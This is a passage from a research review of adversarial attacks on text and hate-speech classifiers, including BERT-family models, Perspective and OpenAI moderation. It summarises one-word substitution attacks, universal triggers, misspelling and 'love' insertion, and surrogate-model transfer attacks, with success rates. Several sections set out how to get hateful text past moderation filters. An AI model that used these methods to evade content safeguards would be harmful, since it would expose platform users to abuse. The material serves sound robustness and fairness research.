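κ and ρ take no account of whether an edited sentence is fluent or similar to the original. To include these, Xu and colleagues built a one-word attack and tried it on 1,000 sentences from each dataset's test set. The attack uses only the 50 words with the highest estimated κ. It tries them in different positions and, from the versions that flip the verdict, picks the one that does best on a combination of similarity and fluency. The result also has to pass the 0.8 similarity check. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of sentences that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

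The table shows the results for three classifiers before any retraining to make them more robust. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. SST-2 is a second sentiment dataset with shorter texts, averaging 20 words. All the ρ values are estimates made with the shortcut, so the true values may be lower.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy before attack | ρ on training texts | ρ on test texts | Attack success rate |
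|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 87.7% | 86.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 85.9% | 85.6% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 89.6% | 87.6% | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 80.6% | 74.7% | 76.6% | 82.1% |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 78.7% | 75.8% | 74.3% | 85.1% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 81.4% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 94.5% | 72.6% | 71.4% | 92.1% |
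| Hate speech | DistilBERT | 93.3% | 73.8% | 72.9% | 94.2% |
| Hate speech | RoBERTa | 94.3% | 73.1% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

The hate-speech classifiers were the most accurate and also had the lowest ρ. BERT labelled 945 in every 1,000 hate-speech test texts correctly, but the attack flipped about 870 of those, leaving 75 still labelled correctly. On training texts, its average κ was at least 27.4%, which means a word picked at random from the vocabulary could, on average, flip more than a quarter of the texts if put in the right place.

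Some of those flips are presumably correct, but without human ratings for the hate-speech texts we can't tell how many. The success rate also combines flips from hateful to harmless with flips from harmless to hateful. A platform would want separate figures, because the first kind leads to under-moderation and the second to over-moderation.

ρ is a poor guide to the success rate. On film reviews, BERT and DistilBERT had nearly the same ρ on training texts, and DistilBERT had the lower ρ on test texts, yet the attack succeeded 20 points more often against BERT. This is possible because ρ averages over the whole vocabulary, while the attack uses 50 words and has to meet the similarity rule.

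The film-review classifiers were also less robust on texts outside their training data. BERT's ρ fell from 86.4% on the training texts to 77.2% on the test texts, so its average κ rose from 13.6% to 22.8%. Platforms mostly classify new posts, so the test figure is more useful. On SST-2, however, BERT's ρ was slightly higher on the test texts.

The one-word attack beat all three rival methods in four of eight cases (BERT and DistilBERT on the three datasets in the table and on news topics), even though the rivals may change several words. On hate speech, for instance, it flipped 92.1% of BERT's correct verdicts, compared with 83.6% for CLARE. CLARE's rate was 49.0% when Xu and colleagues counted only its one-word successes, which greatly understated how many texts a single replacement could flip. CLARE looks for a new edit for each text, whereas the one-word attack starts with words that have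 already worked on many others.

Finding those words takes many queries, though. On film reviews, the one-word attack averaged 470 queries per text, compared with 1,460 for CLARE, but it first required an estimate of κ, which took about 12,000 queries for each sentence used. With 1,000 sentences, the estimate takes around 12 million queries, so an attacker would need to attack more than 12,000 texts before the one-word attack used fewer queries in total than CLARE.

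The success rates also depend on how strictly a study enforces similarity. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), an earlier survey, notes that HotFlip found only a few successful examples with one or two changes under strict rules, one of which required the old and new words to have similar embeddings. Xu and colleagues compared whole sentences, which is more lenient. They also tested other cut-offs on film reviews and news topics, and their attack did about as well as its rivals, or better, at the same level of similarity. That supports the comparison between methods, but the success rates would still be lower under a stricter rule.

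### Applying the results to other classifiers

A word's κ applies only to the classifier and collection of texts used to compute it. A word that changes the verdict on many news items may change few verdicts on film reviews, and retraining a classifier can change the κ of every word. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation because anyone using a new classifier or dataset has to compute κ and ρ again.

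How often one word changes the verdict also depends on the classifier's threshold. The classifiers in the study choose the more probable label, which for two labels means a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold for labelling a post hateful to 0.8 would make it easier to flip hateful posts to harmless and harder to flip harmless posts to hateful, without any change to the model.

Longer texts are probably harder to flip with one word. Xu and colleagues' datasets have average text lengths of 20 to 43 words, similar to many social media posts but much shorter than a detailed hotel review. When Li and colleagues tested CLARE on restaurant reviews of up to 100 words, its successful edits changed an average of 10.3% of the words, or about eight words in an 80-word review. Fazla and colleagues had to change an average of 4.8% of the words in news articles averaging 314 words, or about fifteen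 words per article. Neither method looks for high-impact words in advance, so these figures may overstate how many changes are needed.

Xu and colleagues trained all the classifiers themselves on public datasets, so their results don't show how often one word would change the verdict of a platform's own system, which might have more training data, additional rules or human reviewers. Organisations still use small models like the ones they tested for moderation, but the paper leaves the effect of one-word changes on large language models to future work.

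## Why one word can outweigh the rest of a sentence

The simplest text classifiers give each word a weight, positive if it suggests hate speech and negative if it suggests harmless text, and add up the weights in a post. One word with a large weight can then outweigh all the others. BERT and similar models combine words in far more complicated ways, but they learn from the same kind of data and can end up with similar imbalances.

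### Adding up the evidence

The total is the number z in the score formula, and it is also the logarithm of the odds that the post is hateful:

z = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score. Suppose the words of a hateful post add up to +2. The odds are then e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the score is 0.88. If the writer adds a friendly word with a weight of −3, the total falls to −1, the odds to about 0.37 to 1, and the score to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform would now leave the post up. A replacement can do the same with less extreme weights, because it also takes away the old word's weight. Swapping a word worth +2 for one worth −1 lowers the total by 3 as well.

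Naive Bayes, one of the oldest classification methods, gets its weights by counting. The weight of a word w is

weight(w) = log(P(w | hateful) / P(w | harmless))

where P(w | hateful) is the share of hateful posts that contain the word. A weight of −3 means that the word is about twenty times as common in harmless posts as in hateful ones. The method adds the weights to a starting value, which is the log-odds for a post whose words are still unknown. Adding is only correct if words occur independently of one another within each category, and they don't. "Happy" and "birthday" usually appear together, so naive Bayes counts what is really one piece of evidence twice.

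Even with perfect weights, adding up word scores suits reviews better than hate speech. Praise for the food can offset a complaint about the service, but a kind word does not cancel an insult. Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), which describes experiments with added words, argues that classifiers measure whether a text is mostly hateful, although harmless additions should not affect whether it is hate speech. It would be better to score a post by its most hateful part. If one sentence scores +2 for hate and another scores −3, the sum is −1 but the maximum is still +2.

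Researchers at Aalto University conclude that the problem is built into probabilistic classification and that more complex models won't remove it. This conclusion seems too strong, since a classifier that takes the maximum can still output a probability. A neural network could also learn to ignore friendly words that appear with an insult, but only if its training data contain enough posts with both.

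### Accidental links between words and labels

A classifier that relies on word counts also learns accidental patterns in its training data, which depend on who wrote what. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study from Jigsaw, describes a toxicity model that gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The model had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

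These figures are enough to work out a naive Bayes weight for "gay". In the study's test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and the word's weight would be about +2.5. With a 9.6% toxic share, a comment's score starts at −2.2, so an otherwise neutral comment containing the word would reach +0.3, which corresponds to a probability just over a threshold of 0.5.

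The actual model was a convolutional neural network, which looks at groups of neighbouring words, so it could have learned to tell "I am a gay man" from an insult. Dixon and colleagues explain that it saw too few harmless uses of "gay" in training to stop it linking the word itself with insults. To test this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the identity terms with the most lopsided counts. They then compared false positive rates for sentences that differed only in the identity term. The total gap between the terms' rates and the overall rate shrank by 29%, so most of it remained. In a control model that received 4,620 random passages instead, the gap grew by 5%. Since only the choice of passages differed, this is good evidence that the lopsided counts caused part of the bias.

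In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the much broader claim that every correlation between a single word and a label is suspect. Their example is "amazing", which is more common in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which no word on its own makes any label more likely than another.

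Real datasets depart from this ideal because people do not choose texts evenly. Imagine 200 reviews containing "amazing", half positive and half negative, and suppose the people assembling the dataset reject each negative one with probability r. If r is 0.5, then 100 positive and 50 negative reviews remain, so two thirds of the reviews with the word are positive. In general, the share is

P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

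which rises from 0.5 when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves this share unchanged and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. A word with a 55% positive share is one standard error from an even split after 100 reviews, which could easily be chance, but ten standard errors away after 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues then checked whether models pick up such imbalances. They used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they gave a trained model single words as input and compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical tie to that label against the 50 with the weakest. The strongly tied words, which included ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near", raised the model's probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. However,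 as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, a one-word input is very unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) seriously challenges the broad claim. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only the link between "pizza" and the label is a defect, and it could easily disappear among reviewers with other tastes, whereas "amazing" is unlikely to become negative. Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect sentiment without correlating with the label. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "not" predicts nothing by itself but still reverses the sentiment of the sentences it appears in.

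Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for single-word changes because it depends on whether the edit should change the label. A slur and an identity term may both be common in abusive comments, but only the slur makes a comment abusive. Counts don't distinguish the two, so someone who knows the language and the platform's rules has to decide which words should matter.

### Why models that use context keep the shortcuts

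BERT takes context into account, so it can weigh "friend" differently after an insult than in a birthday message. Its last step is still a weighted sum, but of features of the whole text. Training, however, only rewards correct labels. If a few telling words are enough to label nearly all the training texts correctly, learning how the words fit together does little to improve the model's accuracy on them.

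*Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested this by shuffling the words of sentences that BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, had classified correctly. On the SST-2 sentiment data, the models still classified 84% of the shuffled sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did use word order when the task required it, as in judging whether a sentence was grammatical. On that task they rejected nearly all the shuffled sentences, which cut their accuracy against the original labels from 100% to 51%.

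The sentiment result is partly reasonable, since a person would also guess that a jumbled sentence containing "thrilling" came from a favourable review. Pham and colleagues report that the polarity of a single salient word predicts the label of a whole SST-2 sentence at least 60% of the time. A classifier can therefore score well on this dataset while making little use of sentence structure, and the test score alone won't show this.

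Xu and colleagues examined the ten words with the highest κ (the share of sentences whose label a word can change) on each of two datasets. For news topics, seven of the ten were related to technology, and "Linux" could change the label of 49% of the items. One mention of Linux does not turn a football report into technology news, so they conclude that the classifier probably learned a superficial correlation. For film reviews, the top ten were mostly negative words such as "never", so some of the label changes reflect a real change in meaning.

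They then deleted each word from 1,000 training sentences that contained it. Accuracy, which had been close to 100%, hardly changed on news topics. It fell further on film reviews, but stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. Adding the same words to sentences that lacked them severely reduced accuracy on both datasets.

The classifier can usually identify technology news without the word "Linux", but adding the word to a story on another subject is often enough to get it labelled as technology. Both can be true because the classifier adds up evidence. If "Linux" adds 4 points in favour of technology over sport, a real technology story might score +9 with the word and +5 without it, so deleting it wouldn't change the label. Adding it to a football report that scores −3 would raise the score to +1 and change the label to technology.

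The deletion test has two weaknesses. It assumes that deleting a word leaves the correct label unchanged, but deleting "never" from "I was never bored" turns praise into a complaint, so part of the drop on film reviews comes from the classifier behaving correctly. The classifier was also trained on these sentences, and deletions might cause more errors on new ones. But negation explains only part of the film-review results. Of the 1,000 words with the highest κ, 516 were nouns and 330 were verbs, while only 44 were adverbs, the group that includes "never".

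A large language model that works from a written policy has not learned its labels from one collection of posts, and *xList-Hate* cites signs that such models depend less on the quirks of any one dataset. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested them on sentences that were identical except for the identity term. Differences between groups in how often the models wrongly flagged harmless text largely disappeared, and the rest came from reclaimed slurs, which the tests included only for some groups. But the models still missed some abuse depending on its target. One model missed 30 hateful templates, and in 22 of them it treated misogynistic slurs as personal dislike or a private grievance.

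### One insertion for many texts

If a classifier relies on a word regardless of context, inserting that word should work on otherwise unrelated texts. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) use the term "universal trigger" for a short sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen answer when added to any text in a dataset. They found triggers with a gradient search like HotFlip's, but averaged the gradient over a batch of texts so that the trigger would not be tailored to a single text. A trigger goes in the same place every time and removes nothing, unlike the replacements that κ measures.

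On film reviews, they barred words that express sentiment, because a trigger such as "amazing" would prove little. The search still found three unrelated words, "zoning tapping fiennes", that cut a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. (This was an older type of network than BERT.)

The results on SNLI were more extreme. When the second sentence followed from the first, three models were about 90% accurate, but putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence reduced their accuracy to 0.5% or less. Wallace and colleagues found this trigger using the gradients of only two of the models, and it also worked on the third. Some of these errors might be excusable because "nobody" can change what a sentence says, but "championship" hardly can, and it still brought accuracy below 1% on all three models.

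They traced the effect to the training data, where "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with the contradiction label of any word. Other highly ranked words also worked as triggers, and no gradient search was needed to find them. For example, "tv" lowered one model's accuracy on the same kind of pairs to 1.45%. This is direct evidence of shortcuts, because word counts alone predicted which words would fool the model. All three models had learned from the same sentences, which also explains why the trigger carried over from one to the others.

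### Are the edited sentences simply too strange?

Nobody writes sentences that begin "Championship a man is sleeping", so training data contain nothing like them, and a model's output for such text may be close to arbitrary. Some words may flip verdicts because they make a sentence odd, regardless of the label they usually appear with. Nearly every word could flip the verdict on about one in eight film reviews or more, and it is hard to believe that all these words have a strong accidental link to a label. κ ignores fluency, so a high κ may reflect how odd a word makes sentences rather than its link to a label.

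Word rarity may help explain why changing one word can flip a classifier's verdict. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports consistent differences in frequency between the words that attacks remove and the words they insert, and uses these differences to detect altered texts. The inserted words tend to be rarer, so the model has seen them less often in training. But *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found a much smaller difference in edits written by people, with an effect size of 0.2 standard deviations compared with at least 0.5 for automated methods. The pattern was the same whether or not an edit fooled the model. Rarity may therefore have more to do with how automated methods choose words than with why the verdict flips.

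The wording doesn't have to be odd, either. "I am a gay man" is an ordinary sentence. Early triggers looked jumbled, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes them as easy to detect with simple rules, but some later triggers look less jumbled. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that people found natural and that still worked.

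Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing pairs of words that are equally common, belong to the same part of speech and make a given sentence equally improbable, but differ in how strongly the training data tie them to a label. If shortcuts are responsible, the strongly tied word should flip more predictions, and flip them towards its own label. If oddness is responsible, both words should flip predictions equally often. Researchers could also retrain the classifier. Balancing a word's labels in the training data should weaken the word's effect if the cause is a shortcut, while training on odd sentences should reduce the flips if the cause is oddness.

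Xu and colleagues' measurements allow a rough version of both tests. An average word could flip 9% of the news items, and "Linux" could flip 49%. Most words look as out of place in a football report as "Linux" does, so oddness can't easily account for the 40-point difference. They also further trained their BERT hate-speech classifier on sentences with random words swapped in. On test texts, the average κ fell from 28.6% to 16.8%, but the success rate of the one-word attack fell only from 92.1% to 89.2%. The unfamiliarity of the altered sentences may therefore explain a good part of the effect of ordinary words but much less of the effect of the strongest ones. However, the success rate could stay high even if many of the attack's 50 words weakened, because only one of them has to work on each text. Comparing the strongest words' κ before and after the retraining would be a better test.

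## Tests on commercial sentiment and hate-speech services

Researchers have been sending altered texts to commercial services since 2017, but few of their results concern a single changed word. The clearest single-word results come from CheckList, which swapped and negated words in texts for three sentiment products in 2020, and from a 2024 audit that swapped identity terms in texts for five moderation services. Success rates above 90% come from methods that change as many words as necessary. All these tests used black-box access, usually including the numerical score, so they measure the services and not the decisions of the websites that use them.

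### Sentiment products in 2019 and 2020

TextBugger, an attack published by Li, Ji and colleagues in 2019, finds the words that contribute most to a text's classification and replaces them with synonyms or misspellings until the classification changes. It succeeded on every film review sent to Amazon Comprehend, in under five seconds. This result is weak evidence about single-word changes, because TextBugger can edit many words in one review and its success rate counts misspellings as well as synonyms.

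Ribeiro and colleagues used their testing method, CheckList, on Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon Comprehend. Some tests were invariance tests that swapped one neutral word or name for another. Others used short sentences in which a negation determines the right answer. The table gives the share of test cases that each product failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
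|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one neutral word for another | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| Swap one person's name for another | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Swap one place name for another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negated neutral statement | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% |
| Criticism negated at the end of the sentence | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

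The failures in the top three rows are fickle errors, where the prediction changed but shouldn't have. Nobody chose the new words to fool the products, so an ordinary writer could cause the same errors by accident. One in five of the new place names changed Google's prediction, although a city's name expresses no sentiment.

The negation tests look for the opposite problem, where a product fails to respond to a small word that should matter. They do this without editing any sentences. For sentences like "The food is not poor", either positive or neutral counted as correct, but Google's product still got more than half wrong. Results were worst when the negation came last, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Two of the products got every sentence of this kind wrong.

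All three products passed a simple identity test that the BERT model failed. They labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral whichever identity term the sentence contained. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing such an easy test doesn't show that the products are fair.

The vendors have had more than six years to retrain their products, so these figures are not reliable estimates of failure rates in 2026.

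### Early tests on Perspective

Perspective launched in February 2017, and Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues posted *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* the same month. They misspelt the abusive words in a few comments or put punctuation between the letters. In one case, an extra letter in "idiot" lowered a comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20. They also added "not" to some of the insults, and the scores stayed high. Only the added "not" is a single-word change as defined here, and it exposed an obstinate error, in which the classifier's output stays the same although the correct label has changed.

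In 2018, Aalto University researchers appended "love" to hateful posts to outweigh the hostile words, testing seven research models and then Perspective. They also added typos and removed spaces between words. Their reported result for Perspective combines several methods, so it doesn't show the effect of "love" alone. Among the research models, those that process text character by character were less affected by the edits than those that process whole words.

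Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective more systematically with HateCheck, their collection of test cases. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, Perspective had fewer problems than the research models but struggled with negation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. It correctly classified only about 4% of harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as "No immigrant deserves to die". It also wrongly flagged more than four in five of the replies that condemned hate speech by quoting or mentioning it. These are error rates on fixed sentences, so they don't measure how often changing a word flips the classification, but they suggest that Perspective's classifications depended mostly on the hostile words and little on the word that reversed their meaning.

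In *All You Need is "Leet*, Kahu and Ahuja (2025) resubmitted the altered comments from the 2017 study and found that Perspective now gave them high toxicity scores. The paper's web sources were last accessed in 2019, so the retest probably dates from then. Later tests suggest that Perspective had improved on these published examples but had become little or no better at handling misspellings in general.

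### The audit of five services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues ran their audit from March to August 2024. They first measured how often each service was wrong on unedited texts from four collections, three of which are shown in the table. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, HateXplain contains short, openly hostile posts, and SBIC contains many posts that rely on stereotypes instead of slurs. "FP" and "FN" stand for the false positive and false negative rates.

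| Service | Civil Comments: FP | Civil Comments: FN | HateXplain: FP | HateXplain: FN | SBIC: FP | SBIC: FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

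Perspective's good result on Civil Comments may be partly due to earlier exposure to the data, since its developer, Jigsaw, published that collection. On SBIC, Perspective and OpenAI missed more than half of the hateful posts. Attack success rates exclude these missed posts, even though users can publish them without any edits.

The thresholds are part of the problem. On the fourth collection, ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written text with few slurs, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy was 61.6%. Yet if you picked one hateful and one harmless text at random, Perspective would give the hateful one the higher score 82.9% of the time. The scores therefore distinguished hateful from harmless texts better than the labels produced by the chosen threshold.

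#### Swapping only the identity term

The second experiment comes closest to a single-word test of current moderation services. Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". They put both terms into the same sentence ("Being gay is great", "Being straight is great") and subtracted one score from the other. Any difference must come from the term, because the rest of the sentence is identical.

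Of the 34 swap pairs, 27 replace one word with one word, and the other seven replace one word with two, for example "lesbians" with "straight women". If a sentence mentions the group twice, the swap changes both mentions.

The sentences came from two sources. Templates from the earlier Jigsaw study of identity terms gave 25,738 pairs of sentences averaging five words, half of them toxic. HateXplain gave 9,190 pairs averaging 20 words. About 85% of the HateXplain posts were labelled as hate speech, so they provide less evidence about how the services treat harmless mentions of a group.

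Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the matching term. For the broader label "LGBTQ+", the gap was only 0.05. LGBTQIA+ terms as a group raised scores on all five services in both sets of sentences. Amazon Comprehend showed the strongest effects overall, for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these effects disappeared in sentences that were hateful regardless of the term. OpenAI's service was the least affected by the swaps.

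Naming a minority group sometimes lowered the score instead. Averaged over the five services, "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, whereas "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Terms for Latin American people also tended to score lower than the matching terms for white people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too little abuse aimed at Asian and Latin American people, which would also explain why the services often miss such abuse.

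The audit reports changes in score, so it doesn't show how many verdicts a swap would reverse. An average shift of 0.24 could reverse many verdicts on borderline sentences, but it would leave a friendly sentence that starts at 0.1 well below a threshold of 0.5.

The shifts were generally smaller in hateful sentences, as one would expect from the score formula. If a term adds 1 to z, a sentence with a z of −0.85 goes from a score of 0.30 to 0.54, while a sentence with a z of 3 goes from 0.95 to 0.98. The term may influence the model equally in both cases, but a score already close to 1 has little room to rise.

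This experiment is mainly evidence of over-moderation. It doesn't show how to disguise a hateful post, because swapping the identity term in such a post changes whom it attacks.

#### Which words caused the errors

In a third experiment, the auditors looked for the words that had caused the services' errors. They used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words in a text and calculates how much each word contributes to the score on average. SHAP takes many queries (more than a million here), so they applied it only to texts that a service had misclassified. Of the 50 groups of words that did most to make Google's service flag harmless texts, 26 were identity terms.

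Two of the auditors then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and assigned a cause to each. Identity terms in otherwise neutral sentences made up 27% of the causes they recorded for Microsoft's false positives. For Perspective's false positives, such terms made up 6% of the causes and misread slurs made up 23%. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of the causes for every service.

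Positive words in hateful texts caused 4% to 9% of the misses, depending on the service. Friendly vocabulary could therefore still hide abuse in 2024, six years after the experiments with "love", though it was a minor cause compared with hate that contains no obviously hateful words. Disguised spellings caused at most 3% of the misses, but the collections may simply contain few of them, since most of the people writing these posts were not trying to fool a classifier.

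### HateBench and its replication

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate attempts to evade hate-speech classifiers. They had six large language models write texts about 34 identity groups and labelled the results by hand. They then took 120 hateful texts that three classifiers had all flagged: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and TweetHate, an open model available for download. Five automated methods edited each text until the classifier no longer flagged it or the method had no more edits to try.

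Two of the methods, PWWS and TextFooler, replace influential words with synonyms. DeepWordBug misspells them, and TextBugger replaces some and misspells others. The fifth method uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text.

In a replication published in September 2026, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the attacks on the same 120 texts and then on a new random sample of 120 from the same collection. By then OpenAI had retired text-moderation, the model in the original study, so they tested its successor, omni-moderation. The table gives the attack success rates. "Restricted" means that TextFooler was not allowed to change words that refer to identity groups.

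| Method | Perspective, original study | Perspective, same texts | Perspective, fresh sample | OpenAI, original study (older model) | OpenAI, same texts (newer model) | OpenAI, fresh sample (newer model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| TextBugger | 84.9% | 86.6% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| PWWS | 93.3% | 93.3% | 84.2% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
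| TextFooler | 96.6% | 96.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| TextFooler, restricted | 85.2% | 85.7% | 76.7% | 95.5% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrase | 82.4% | 84.9% | 79.8% | 93.9% | 92.0% | 91.5% |

Replacing words was again the most effective approach, though on the fresh sample paraphrasing came within a fraction of a point of TextFooler against OpenAI's service. Misspelling was the least effective, but it still got about seven in ten texts past Perspective, so any fixes Jigsaw made for the misspelt examples from 2017 had not solved the problem of misspelling in general.

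Becker and colleagues also generated a new collection of texts, partly with newer language models, and attacked 120 of them. TextFooler succeeded on 91.7% of these against Perspective and 96.5% against omni-moderation, so the weakness is evidently not limited to one set of texts.

#### How many words the attacks changed

None of these figures measures how often a single-word change succeeds. In the original attacks, TextFooler changed 11.9% of the words against Perspective and 11.0% against OpenAI's service. The median HateBench text has 50 words, so an attack on a text of that length would typically change five or six. Some attacks must have succeeded with fewer changes, perhaps with only one, but neither study reports how many did.

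Xu and colleagues found that about half of TextFooler's successful attacks on film reviews changed a single word, but we can't assume the same share for HateBench. Its texts are longer, the classifiers are different, and a hateful text may contain several hostile words that all have to be changed.

The amount of editing needed also depends on the threshold. An attack on Perspective counted as successful only if it pushed the score below 0.356, so a site that acts only on scores above 0.7 would let the text through after fewer edits.

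#### Whether the texts were still hateful

To find out how many of the successful edits had caused real classification errors, three of the HateBench researchers read a sample of the edited texts and judged whether each was still hateful towards the same group. For TextFooler, 73.3% of the sampled texts that had got past Perspective were, as were 92.6% of those that had got past OpenAI's model. Most of the rest no longer targeted that group, because TextFooler tended to replace identity terms, which strongly influence the score.

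Barring changes to identity terms fixed most of this. With the restriction, 95.4% of the sampled texts for Perspective and 96.2% of those for OpenAI were still equally hateful. The success rate fell, but if the samples are representative, the restricted method got more texts past Perspective with their hatefulness intact, about 81% (0.852 × 0.954) compared with about 71% for the unrestricted method (0.966 × 0.733).

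Paraphrasing succeeded against Perspective on 82.4% of the texts, but only 34.8% of the sampled paraphrases were as hateful as the originals. In many of the successes, Perspective had correctly judged a text that had become milder or changed the subject.

The replication's own check covered only ten texts for each method and classifier, but it supports the same conclusion. For both Perspective and omni-moderation, all ten texts from the restricted attack remained hateful toward the same target.

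#### Why the original rates were too high

The replication found a flaw in how the original 120 texts were chosen. A text needed a score of at least 0.055 from OpenAI's model to enter the sample, but an attack counted as successful once the score fell below 0.37. The sample could therefore include texts that already counted as harmless before any editing, and Becker and colleagues found six of these. The sample could also include texts just above 0.37, which take very little editing to push below it.

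The six texts probably did not inflate the rates directly, because the researchers seem to have left them out. The published rates for OpenAI's model fit a total of 114 texts, since 97.4% is 111 out of 114 and no whole number out of 120 gives that figure. The texts just above the line are more likely to have inflated the rates.

On the fresh sample, which used the same thresholds for choosing texts and attacking them, success rates fell by about six percentage points on average. They fell at least as much for Perspective, whose threshold had already been consistent, possibly because all three classifiers had to flag every text. A stricter requirement for one classifier selects more blatant texts, which the others probably score higher too. Chance also plays a part, since the margin of error is about five points either way with 120 texts and a success rate near 90%.

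#### The newer OpenAI model

On the original texts, five of the six attacks in the table succeeded less often against omni-moderation than against its predecessor, and the average success rate across all six was about four percentage points lower. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The exception is the restricted TextFooler attack, whose success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%. This is the most encouraging result in the replication because this attack best preserves the hateful meaning.

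Unrestricted TextFooler did slightly better against the newer model, at 99.1%. Becker and colleagues point out that many of its edits replaced identity terms, so omni-moderation may have been right to pass some of the edited texts. Even so, omni-moderation let through more than 80% of texts under the restricted attack, which makes it only slightly robust. The replication concludes that no service it tested could be relied on against a determined attacker.

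Becker and colleagues also found the identity-term problem. When they chose each classifier's threshold to maximise its F1, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508. Many of the wrongly flagged texts contained the word "gay". The problem did not appear in the original study's results, so the choice of threshold seems to have exposed it.

### Attacks through a local copy

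In HateBench, TextFooler found successful edits by trial and error, sending Perspective an average of 329 queries per text, nearly all slight variations on the same hateful passage. The replication kept to Perspective's standard limit of one request per second, so each text took about five minutes. A service could detect such runs of similar queries if it monitored for them.

Shen and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could do the trial and error on a different model. They collected a service's labels for several thousand texts and trained their own model, called a surrogate, to give the same labels. They then edited hateful texts until the surrogate no longer flagged them, and submitted each finished text to the real service once.

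The surrogates imitated the services well on ordinary texts. One based on RoBERTa agreed with Perspective on 95.5% of the test texts and with OpenAI's model on 93.6%. TextFooler fooled the Perspective surrogate 99.2% of the time, but only 47.1% of the edited texts got past Perspective itself. The corresponding figure for OpenAI's model was 32.7%.

Two classifiers can agree on nearly all ordinary texts while relying on different words. An edit that removes only the words the surrogate relies on may therefore leave in place many of the words the real service uses.

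The success rates also depended on the surrogate, dropping to 37.8% for Perspective and 25.4% for OpenAI when BERT replaced RoBERTa. With RoBERTa as the surrogate, using its gradients raised the rates only a little in the original study, from 47.1% to 48.7% for Perspective and from 32.7% to 37.2% for OpenAI.

Becker and colleagues got similar results on their fresh sample (43.3% for Perspective and 29.7% for omni-moderation with a RoBERTa surrogate). On the newly generated texts, omni-moderation had the higher figure, at 40.2% compared with 32.5% for Perspective. They suggest that OpenAI may have improved its model more on texts like those in the original collection than on others.

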